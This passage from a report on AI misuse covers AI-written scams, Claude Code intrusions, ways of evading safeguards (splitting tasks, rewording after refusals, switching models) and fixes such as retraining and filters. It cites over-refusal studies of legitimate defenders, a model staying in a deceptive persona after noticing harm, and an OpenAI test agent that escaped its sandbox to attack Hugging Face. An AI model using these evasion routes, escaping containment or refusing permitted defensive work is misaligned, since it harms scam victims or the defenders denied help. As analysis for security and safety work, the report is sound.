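A case from February 2026, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", shows how such requests fit together. The scammers had ChatGPT write adverts for a luxury dating agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to translate and write messages urging them to pay for a series of "missions", ending with the largest demand, called the "kill".

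The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as writing daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each victim and translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. One user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it couldn't verify the scammers' figures.

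In a second case, "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT most often for translation, but also to write replies in the style of a lawyer and to produce fake bar association membership cards. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms have warned the public about the scam.

The Cambodian gang that WhatsApp spotted ran scams involving romance, investment, gambling and fake police fines. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that its members used ChatGPT to run fake personas, translate messages and create images of forged passports and legal notices. Others kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which suggests that some of the people using ChatGPT were victims too. The gang may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its members wrote of individual victims losing thousands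 of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm those losses. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't publish their number.

OpenAI doesn't mention any refusals in its accounts of these three scams. ChatGPT may have refused some requests, but it did produce the forged passports and the lawyers' cards. Those are easier to recognise as fraudulent than a translated love letter, so stricter refusals could have helped prevent that part of the scams.

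OpenAI divides a scam into the ping (the first contact), the zing (the emotional pressure) and the sting (the demand for money). Most of the experiments in the section on phishing emails measured only whether people clicked, the response to a ping. In a romance scam, much of the scammers' use of AI comes later, in long conversations that those experiments didn't include.

Even so, the AI's writing may not be what makes a scam succeed. OpenAI found that targeted adverts seemed to matter a lot in "Date Bait". In a separate propaganda case, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. This fits the American university experiment, in which an email's subject affected clicks far more than its author did. OpenAI also has an interest in this conclusion, since its product does the writing.

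### The fake dating apps

Anthropic describes a scam that used far less human labour. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid for more messages with in-app coins. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

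Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted in its reasoning that the exchange was harmful, for example because a user had revealed a serious illness, but still replied in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. That seems slightly too generous to the safeguards, because the instructions told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. A legitimate role-play app might include the first instruction to preserve the illusion, but its users would know they were talking to software. Claude couldn't tell whether these users knew, but it could have treated the two instructions together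 as a warning sign.

### Malware and hacking

Two cases from 2025 involved Claude Code. In the first, which Anthropic published in August, a criminal stole data and demanded money for it. Claude studied the stolen financial records to decide how much to ask for, then produced alarming ransom notes that appeared on the victims' screens, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Unlike analysing a company's accounts, which is normal office work, writing a ransom note is openly criminal.

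The second case, from November 2025, was a spying campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for people who abuse AI.) The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and chose the next step. The attackers used this setup to break into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

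In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. GTG-1002 used Claude for 30 attack techniques. The typical account used it for 16, and several accounts that they rated low-risk used it for more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude carried out one step after another with little human involvement, which a benchmark that scores each request separately wouldn't capture.

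The comparison covers 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026:

| What the user wanted Claude's help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

These percentages don't describe everyone who misuses Claude. All 832 people broke Anthropic's rules on cyberattacks, so someone who only had scam messages translated would probably not be among them. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify. This may have inflated the share of people who had misused Claude Code (about 80%), because a long programming session leaves far more detail than a few chat messages.

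Phishing became 8.6% less common among the recorded techniques between the first and second halves of the year, while searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. They may be right about this group, but phishing could also have fallen because some phishers moved to other models or became harder to detect.

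One of the 2026 cases is unusually similar to a refusal test. An Iranian user or group, GTG-30006, used free Claude accounts to build spying tools and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were obviously malicious. Anthropic admits its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

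The finished tools included a fake antivirus login page that captured passwords, and spyware that recorded keystrokes and copied passwords from Chrome. Anthropic saw the user build and test these tools but did not see the user attack anyone with them, and it banned the accounts.

If "nine out of ten" means exactly ten requests, the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from 60% to 98%. The high refusal rate didn't prevent the project, which is the more useful finding. Cato's researcher had obtained a Chrome password stealer by inventing a fictional world. Much of the Iranian project needed no such story, because a request for one part of a web page rarely reveals what the whole page is for.

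The most automated phishing comes from GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage. The operators built AI workflows that registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. They mainly tricked people into granting them access through a genuine sign-in page. They took emails from at least eight organisations. Anthropic doesn't mention any refusals in this case.

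GTG-20006 also had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until none detected it. Laboratory tests like RedCode-Gen submitted finished code to antivirus engines only once, so they provide little evidence about attackers who can keep revising. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". That caution makes sense because the AI agents in the Sophos case overstated their success at evasion.

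This is one of the few cases that outsiders had also seen from the victims' side. The group had hijacked hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests to pages that delivered malware. Microsoft published its own report on that method in July 2026, and Anthropic could add how the attackers had used AI.

### How offenders differ from testers

Some offenders reword a request after a refusal, much as the Reuters reporters did. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Others lie about who they are. A weapons developer whom Anthropic believes was working for China's defence industry posed as an American defence manufacturer. These cases aren't phishing, but they show that real offenders use rewordings and cover stories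 as testers do.

The scammers in OpenAI's cases mostly did not need a cover story. A tester wants a complete phishing email from one conversation because that gives a clear result, but a gang can ask for a profile text one day and a translation the next, and have its staff put the pieces together. Cisco's tests of long conversations come closer to this than single-request tests do, but they would still miss a project spread over separate sessions or accounts.

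To test for this, researchers could split the work of building a fake bank login page into 20 ordinary tasks, send each in a new session and check whether the assembled page worked. They would also need to send the same tasks on behalf of a real bank's web developer. If the model can't distinguish the attacker from the developer, stricter refusals would stop both, and only evidence from across the account could separate them.

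Real attacks can also last much longer than most tests. According to Anthropic, some of its 2026 cases involved groups of agents that worked for hours or days with little supervision, though people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. JAWS-Bench is closer to these attacks than a benchmark with one answer per request, but the goal of each task was still a single program.

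Offenders also move between models, sometimes because one refuses. Anthropic found a service for biology researchers that automatically sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI says the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

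Both cases support the argument that safety depends on the weakest capable model, at least for organised groups. But using several models doesn't always mean that one of them refused. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third for images, much as a legitimate company might. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted more offenders using several models, including Chinese-language accounts that sought ChatGPT's help with phishing.

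Only one of Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may have kept criminals away, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 only partway through that period, and the older models were evidently good enough for most of what these users wanted.

### Why nobody can count the misuse

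The companies choose which cases to publish, and nobody outside can check what they left out. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. This selection favours spying and elaborate automation over petty crime, such as using ChatGPT to correct the spelling in a parcel scam. A company that searches harder will find more cases, so a long list doesn't mean that its chatbot is less safe than a rival's.

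For the same reason, changes over time are hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rest can't show how fast misuse is growing either, because the total number of offenders, including those Anthropic missed, is unknown.

Selection matters a great deal for claims about attackers' skill, but less for the claim that a certain kind of misuse happens at all, since one well-documented case establishes that. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that some of its cases would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is an informed judgement, but Anthropic has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Some of the attackers also weren't beginners. Two members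 of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying in a computing school, and one had interned at a security company.

The best-supported finding is that translation and routine messages make up a large part of how scammers use ChatGPT. Former scam workers and OpenAI's investigators report this independently. Three workers are a tiny sample, and OpenAI saw only the accounts it caught, but the two sources agree despite having different limitations. None of these reports provides the information outsiders would need to estimate how common such misuse is: how many accounts each company bans for fraud, how it finds them, and what share of their requests the model refused before the ban.

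## How developers turn findings into safeguards

A developer that learns of a failure can retrain the model, adjust the filters around it or change the rules for accounts. Companies rarely describe a repair from start to finish, and Google wouldn't say how it had changed Gemini after the Reuters investigation. But published research shows how most of the individual steps work and what their drawbacks are.

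### From a report to a repair

Suppose a reporter tells a developer that its chatbot wrote a fake tax demand after she said it was for a training course. The developer's staff start by trying to reproduce the failure in the same product with the same settings. One try isn't enough, because if the failure happens in one session out of 20, staff need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Developers then grade the failure to decide how urgent it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) grades unsafe answers from OpenAI's models on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. A fake tax demand might rank fairly high on that scale, since it can cost a victim their savings, but would probably score zero in the Frontier Model Forum's draft system.

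Next, staff turn the one example into many, because a model trained on a single request may learn to refuse little else. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) show how this can work for malware in *MoCHA*. They started with 387 short descriptions, such as malware disguised as a game, and had a language model expand them into 1,821 requests. The model then rewrote the requests using 17 known jailbreak strategies, which produced another 5,430. It also broke malicious tasks into 3,601 conversations of up to five harmless-looking steps. Each step has a label for how suspicious the conversation has become by then, so a model can learn when to stop helping.

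The developer chooses a repair based on the failure. A filter can block a known trick while the company prepares better training for the next model. An account rule suits misuse that no single message reveals, as when scam offices sent ChatGPT one ordinary translation request after another. Finally, the developer adds the case to a regression test, a set of past failures that it runs again on every new version. Later training for another purpose can weaken an earlier repair, and without this test the developer might not notice until a reporter pointed it out.

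### Bounties and protection for testers

Companies learn of some failures from their own testers and of others from journalists or researchers who write to them. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults, is a more formal channel. OpenAI has run one for security vulnerabilities since April 2023 and has paid rewards for 409 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, it opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

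OpenAI's new programme concentrates on agents that outsiders can hijack, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and threats to accounts and the platform, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that a report must identify a fault in the design or implementation of a current product. An agent that sent thousands of scam emails might qualify, since the programme covers disallowed actions at scale. A single phishing email written in a chat window doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

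OpenAI focuses most on jailbreaks in the areas where it fears the most harm. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). That much money can attract people who would otherwise keep a jailbreak to themselves or sell it. But it also draws skilled testers towards biology and away from fraud, where jailbreaks are much easier to find.

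Uninvited testers take a legal risk. OpenAI's usage policies ban unsolicited safety testing, so someone who reports a failure may be admitting to a breach. Stanford HAI, a research institute, says such terms in effect threaten outside researchers with bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research. The FAR.AI talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that companies give some researchers explicit permission, which leaves less well-connected people afraid of losing their accounts or job prospects.

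In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that the company wanted to extend to AI the protection that security researchers already get, partly through a US Justice Department policy.

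The safe harbor binds only the organisation that adopts it, and HackerOne notes that each bounty programme still decides which products are in scope. A reporter who tests six chatbots for phishing would therefore need six companies to adopt the safe harbor, and each would have to include its consumer app in the programme's scope.

### What retraining achieves

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models from around 2024 on the requests they had built. The closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rejected between 13% and 54.5% of the requests. Attackers did much better when they split a task over several messages. GPT-4o's rejection rate was 45 percentage points lower for conversations than for single messages.

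The researchers then trained nine open-weight models on 10,084 of their examples. They used low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and an $r$ of 16, that means about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

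Zhou and colleagues excluded logic bombs from the training to test whether it carried over to a new type of malware. A logic bomb lies dormant until a set date or event. The table gives results for four of the nine models, before and after training.

| Model | Rejected, familiar types | Rejected, logic bombs | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60% → 88.5% | 38% → 71% | 80.1 → 79.3 |
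| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 15.5% → 33.5% | 13% → 28.5% | 60.0 → 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 5% → 42% | 2.5% → 28% | 57.1 → 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% → 55% | 16% → 47% | 55.6 → 58.9 |
| Average of all nine | 27.5% → 55.2% | 17.1% → 40.0% | 63.1 → 62.2 |

(The averages are calculated from the published results. The familiar types are those in the training data.)

The gains of "up to 36%" on these requests and "up to 32.4%" on tests by other researchers, cited in the abstract and introduction, are in percentage points. DeepSeek-Coder's rise from 5% to 42%, for instance, is 37 points but more than an eightfold increase.

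The 32.4-point figure is the paper's published average gain on one outside test, MaliciousGPT, not a maximum. The nine models' gains on that test actually average 25.2 points. This is probably an arithmetic slip, because adding the nine gains and dividing by seven gives the published average for each of the four outside tests. The largest single gain on MaliciousGPT was 62 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The corrected average on RMCBench is about 22 points.

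Even with the corrections, this is a large improvement from a modest amount of training. The training also did far more than a simpler fix, a system prompt that told the models to watch for malicious requests. The prompt raised the average rejection rate by between 3 and 4 points, and two of the nine models rejected fewer requests with it. Still, the retrained models failed on average to reject almost half of the familiar requests and 60% of those for logic bombs.

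Coding scores fell by 0.5 to 3.9 points in eight of the nine models and rose in the other. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training preserves the models' usefulness, but the coding tests consist of ordinary programming exercises, so a model that refused every question about malware, including a defender's, would have done just as well on them. The researchers didn't measure how often the retrained models refused harmless security questions, where a loss of usefulness would be most likely to appear.

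### Why filters can change faster

Retraining a chatbot can change its behaviour in unrelated ways, so the developer has to repeat many tests before release. A classifier performs only one task, so the developer can retrain it, test it on that task and deploy it without changing the chatbot's weights. The developer can also withdraw the classifier if it blocks too much, or use it to protect several chatbots.

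The quickest adjustment is to move the threshold at which the filter blocks a request. Let $p$ be the filter's estimate of the chance that a request is malicious, $H$ the harm from answering a malicious request and $B$ the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected harm exceeds the expected cost, $pH > (1-p)B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a company considers $H$ to be 50 times as large as $B$, it should block any request with more than about a 2% chance of being malicious. About 98% of the requests just above that threshold would be legitimate. A high rate of blocked defenders may therefore be a deliberate choice by a company that fears cyberattacks much more than annoying its customers. It can also mean that the filter is bad at distinguishing malicious requests from legitimate ones.

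In cybersecurity, nearly all refusals now come from filters, at least when the user asks for help with a real software flaw. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on three tasks for each of 430 vulnerable programs: finding and explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and building a working exploit. Tests of the seven closed models produced 5,614 refusals, 99.5% of which came from the provider's filter or a switch to another model rather than from the model itself.

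The newer filters also act much sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol processed an average of 26,533 tokens (words or pieces of words) before a refusal, and GPT-6.1 Sol only 262. Timing matters because an agent saves files as it works. A count of refusals would have recorded twelve cases as successes for the safeguards even though the filter stopped Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra only after the agent had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its folder.

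Simple filters often refuse harmless requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences on safe requests, including a set written to look suspicious, and concludes that fixed rules are the most prone to this error. The results varied so much between models that a developer can't assume a defence's published error rate will apply to its own chatbot.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

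A filter can usually only allow or block an answer, but OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5, gives the model more options. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three responses: a full answer when the request is harmless, general guidance without working details when the subject is restricted, and a refusal that suggests alternatives when no part of the answer would be safe.

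Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how ransomware spreads through an office network and wants the code. Working code might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness. An explanation of the usual routes, with advice on closing them, could score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, which makes it the best of the three. (These scores are invented.)

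OpenAI also changed the rule that defines an unsafe answer. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", so a model may describe car thieves' methods in general terms but not give instructions. If the user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even a general description.

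Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the training by building two versions of a smaller model, one trained for safe completion and one trained to refuse, that were otherwise the same. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 requests from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's older model o3 by somewhat wider margins, but those two models differ in many other ways.

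For openly malicious requests, Yuan and colleagues report that helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition, so any model that adds a safety warning or a suggestion to its refusal will score higher. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers to malicious requests slightly more often in the category that covers crime, though they think the extra failures were probably less serious. I know of no reason to doubt the human ratings, but OpenAI both developed the method and ran the test, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

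A partial answer can be all a network defender needs or it can be useless, depending on the task. A general account of how a keylogger hides itself is enough for a training talk. An analyst writing a rule to detect one particular keylogger needs the details that the model leaves out, and may not realise that anything is missing. Even general answers can be unsafe, as *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found by testing models on matched versions of the same task with different apparent purposes.

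### Defenders who are refused

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced a measure of what safeguards cost defenders, using security questions that sound malicious but are harmless:

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests sent}}$$

Several models of the time refused fewer than 15% of these questions, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. These rates measure over-refusal on a single subject.

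In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from a US contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall (19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3). They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. These rates include both vague answers and outright refusals, which a program identified by searching for typical phrases.

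Surprisingly, the models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the contest or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have explained themselves more often when asking for something sensitive. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the explanations caused some of the refusals. But if they reran only the refused prompts, part of that fall would have happened by chance.

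They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined a claim of permission with a word such as "exploit". The published percentages imply only about ten such prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 76%.

*CyberDualEval* suggests that the problem has grown with newer models. Three security experts scored each proof of concept by how far it would take an attacker towards a real attack. Saebo and colleagues counted proofs of concept in the lower half of the scale as safe, along with all requests to find and explain a flaw. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

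GPT-6 Astra's 28% refusal rate on safe requests comes almost entirely from which proofs of concept Saebo and colleagues counted as safe. Astra explained 425 of the 430 flaws but refused every proof of concept, including 157 counted as safe. That classification is debatable, since pairs of experts disagreed on whether a proof of concept was safe about 18% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's 62% rate is much harder to defend, because it refused nearly half of the requests merely to find and explain a flaw.

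However, in almost all of Opus 5.5's refusals, Anthropic's filter had passed the request to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues stopped the test at that point and recorded a refusal. A real user might have received a good answer from Opus 5, so the 62% measures how often people lose access to the newest model, not how often they get no help.

Stating a purpose also didn't help defenders in a smaller test with 50 of the programs. Opus 5.5 answered 53% of safe requests when the user gave no explanation, and between 37% and 51% when the user claimed to be a student, a security engineer, a paid tester or a researcher. With GPT-5.6 Terra, explanations mainly made the model more willing to answer risky requests. It refused 54.5% of those when the user gave no explanation, but only 20.8% when the user mentioned a lab assignment, which anyone can claim to have.

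### Different safeguards for different users

These refusals hindered defenders in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff wanted to use a leading commercial model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of genuine attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the attacker was an OpenAI test, run with the models' safeguards switched off, that had escaped its sandbox.

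OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Such programmes check who the user is and then relax some safeguards. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as examples. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while vetted users can get more help. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos works the same way.

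The formula for the filter's threshold shows why vetting users can work. Suppose 5% of people who ask a public chatbot for an exploit are criminals, but only 0.5% of vetted users who ask for one are. If the threshold is 2%, the company should refuse the public and help the vetted users, even if their requests are identical. Vetting provides evidence of a user's purpose that the text of a request lacks, and it is hard to fake, unlike a claim in a prompt.

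Vetting has weaknesses. It takes time, and Hugging Face got access only after it had needed it. Small organisations may never apply. Vetted accounts are also attractive to thieves, and criminals can get hold of paying customers' access, as the hacktivist did who attacked European parties with other people's API keys. Vetting is also hard to apply to phishing, because far more people write emails to customers than write exploits for a living, and a company can't vet them all.

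Critics of the current arrangement want defenders to have open-weight models, which no provider can block. After the incident, Nvidia announced an alliance to promote them for security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access could equally favour attackers where they have a strong advantage, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the question. *CyberDualEval* supports part of each argument. The three open-weight models completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks, more than any closed model at the main threshold, but they completed 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

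### Whether a repair covers more than the reported wording

To tell how far a repair extends, outsiders need to send new requests rather than repeat the reported one. The new requests need to differ from the original in known ways, such as a paraphrase or a version that changes only the scam or only the excuse.

One way to summarise the result is to divide the improvement on new requests by the improvement on familiar ones:

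$$G = \frac{\text{gain on new requests}}{\text{gain on familiar requests}}$$

A repair that blocks only the reported wording has a $G$ near 0, and one that covers the whole problem has a $G$ near 1. In the MOCHA experiment, the average gain was 22.9 points for logic bombs and 27.7 for familiar types of malware, which gives a $G$ of about 0.83. That is encouraging, but the same language model and jailbreak strategies produced both sets of requests, so the retrained models may have learned to recognise the requests' shared style. The 22-point gain on RMCBench is better evidence because other researchers wrote those requests.

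*OpenSafeIntent*, however, reports that models can switch between safe and unsafe behaviour after a minor paraphrase, and that average scores hide this. A developer could therefore fix a failure and see the chatbot's overall score improve, but the chatbot could still write the fake tax demand when someone rewords the request slightly.

A small test can't reliably show whether a repair worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 40% to 20%, a tester needs about 80 requests before the repair and 80 after it. Reuters made only a handful of attempts per chatbot, which would have been far too few even if its reporters had retested Gemini. The requests should also be new to the developer. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks out of its public leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that defences already exist for every type of weakness FAR.AI found. Grok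 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had those weaknesses, so one company's repairs evidently don't reach its rivals automatically.

A filter that blocks every mention of a tax office would have a perfect $G$, so the test also needs harmless requests. Saebo and colleagues combine results on both kinds of request by adding the share of safe requests that a model answers to the share of risky ones that it refuses, then subtracting 1. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.72, the highest of the ten models, but a simple rule to explain flaws and never demonstrate them would have scored 0.73.

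## How security teams use the findings

Security teams can use the tests to decide what attacks to expect. They should assume that any attacker can write fluent emails that include facts about the recipient, for a few cents each, and that malware will arrive in versions no antivirus company has seen before.

Good grammar is therefore no longer a sign that an email is safe, though bad writing is still a reason for suspicion. When Heiding and colleagues asked people in their trial why they had trusted an email, they cited language and layout about as often for the AI's emails as for the human experts'. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use their own web domain. Checking the sender's address is a better habit than looking for spelling mistakes, though it fails when the email comes from a colleague's hijacked account.

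### What phishing training achieves

Many organisations rely on training to teach staff such habits. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured its effect in an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Every employee received one simulated phishing email a month. The ten emails used covered subjects such as a shared document, a traffic ticket and a new dress code.

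The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four, they saw training, which was either a static page of tips or an interactive quiz, and either generic or adapted to the email they had just fallen for.

Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 11.9% to 12.2% in the four training groups, a difference of about 1.7 percentage points. (These averages are calculated from the published rates.) After adjusting for which email people received and their earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues estimate that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. That would lower a 13.8% click rate by only about 1.1 points.

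The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email asking them to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the link in one about a change to the vacation policy. If clicks fall from one drill to the next, the later email may just have been easier to spot, so a company can't credit its training unless a control group received the same emails.

This kind of training reaches only the people who click, typically about 10% of staff per drill. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24%. People who completed an interactive quiz had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left theirs unfinished. Ho and colleagues think the quiz itself may have helped, since people who completed a static page of tips did no better than those who didn't. But the quiz takes more effort to finish than the page,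 so the people who finished it may have been more careful to begin with.

UC San Diego Health also requires employees to take an online security course every year. How recently they had taken it made no clear difference to their clicks. The estimated odds of clicking were 0.2% lower for every 30 days since the course, when they should have been higher if recent training helped. Everyone in the analysis had taken the course at some point, so the result doesn't show how people would do without it.

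UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* extends the conclusion to training at most large companies. Data from one medical centre can't establish that, but other large trials give similar results. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which people who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, cites a trial of 12,511 employees that found no significant benefit from either lectures or interactive training. Laboratory studies have had more favourable results, but their volunteers agreed to spend time on the material, up to 15 minutes in one case.

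The Braunschweig researchers recommend adding personalised attacks to training, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work. The advice is reasonable, because people who expect phishing to be impersonal may trust any email that mentions their current project. But none of these studies tested whether such training reduces clicks, and the San Diego trial gives some reason to doubt it, because training pages that showed people the email they had fallen for worked no better than generic ones.

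Personalised examples may be more useful for teaching people what to do with a suspicious email. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people were less likely to say they would report the more personalised emails. A team could show staff two versions of the same message, one with correct details about a colleague's project and one with a mistake, and ask them to report both. This would teach staff that correct details don't prove a message is genuine. Ho and colleagues recorded clicks but not reports, so their results don't show whether training makes people report more attacks or report them sooner.

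### Defences that work after someone is fooled

In San Diego, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the last one. An attacker who keeps trying will therefore fool someone in almost any large organisation, and BIFOLD's summary advises planning on the assumption that some accounts will fall into criminals' hands. It makes sense to rank defences by what they still do at that point:

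| Defence | Effect once someone has fallen for the message | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys or security keys | A fake login page collects nothing that works on the real site | Malware, and permissions granted on a genuine page |
| Confirming payments by a second channel | The money stays put until someone checks | Theft of data |
| Limits on what each account can reach | The attacker gets less from each account | The first break-in still happens |
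| Training | Helps only if the person reports the mistake | Most people skip it |
| Email filters and less public data | None, because they act earlier | Messages that get through |

A passkey replaces the password with a secret that never leaves the user's phone or computer. A security key is a small physical device that works the same way. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device uses the secret to sign it. The browser includes the website's address in what the device signs, so a signature made for a look-alike address won't work on the real site, even if the user doesn't notice the wrong address.

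A one-time code sent by text message isn't tied to the site's address the way a passkey is. If someone types the code into a fake page, the criminal can enter it on the real one a few seconds later. An organisation that introduces passkeys but still lets people log in with a password and a code is still vulnerable to this attack.

Passkeys also don't protect people who grant access to an attacker's app on a genuine sign-in page, the method used by the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's reports. Malware on the user's computer can also bypass them by copying the small file that keeps the browser logged in. To defend against these attacks, the team can restrict which apps staff may connect to their accounts and make sure it can quickly end an account's open sessions.

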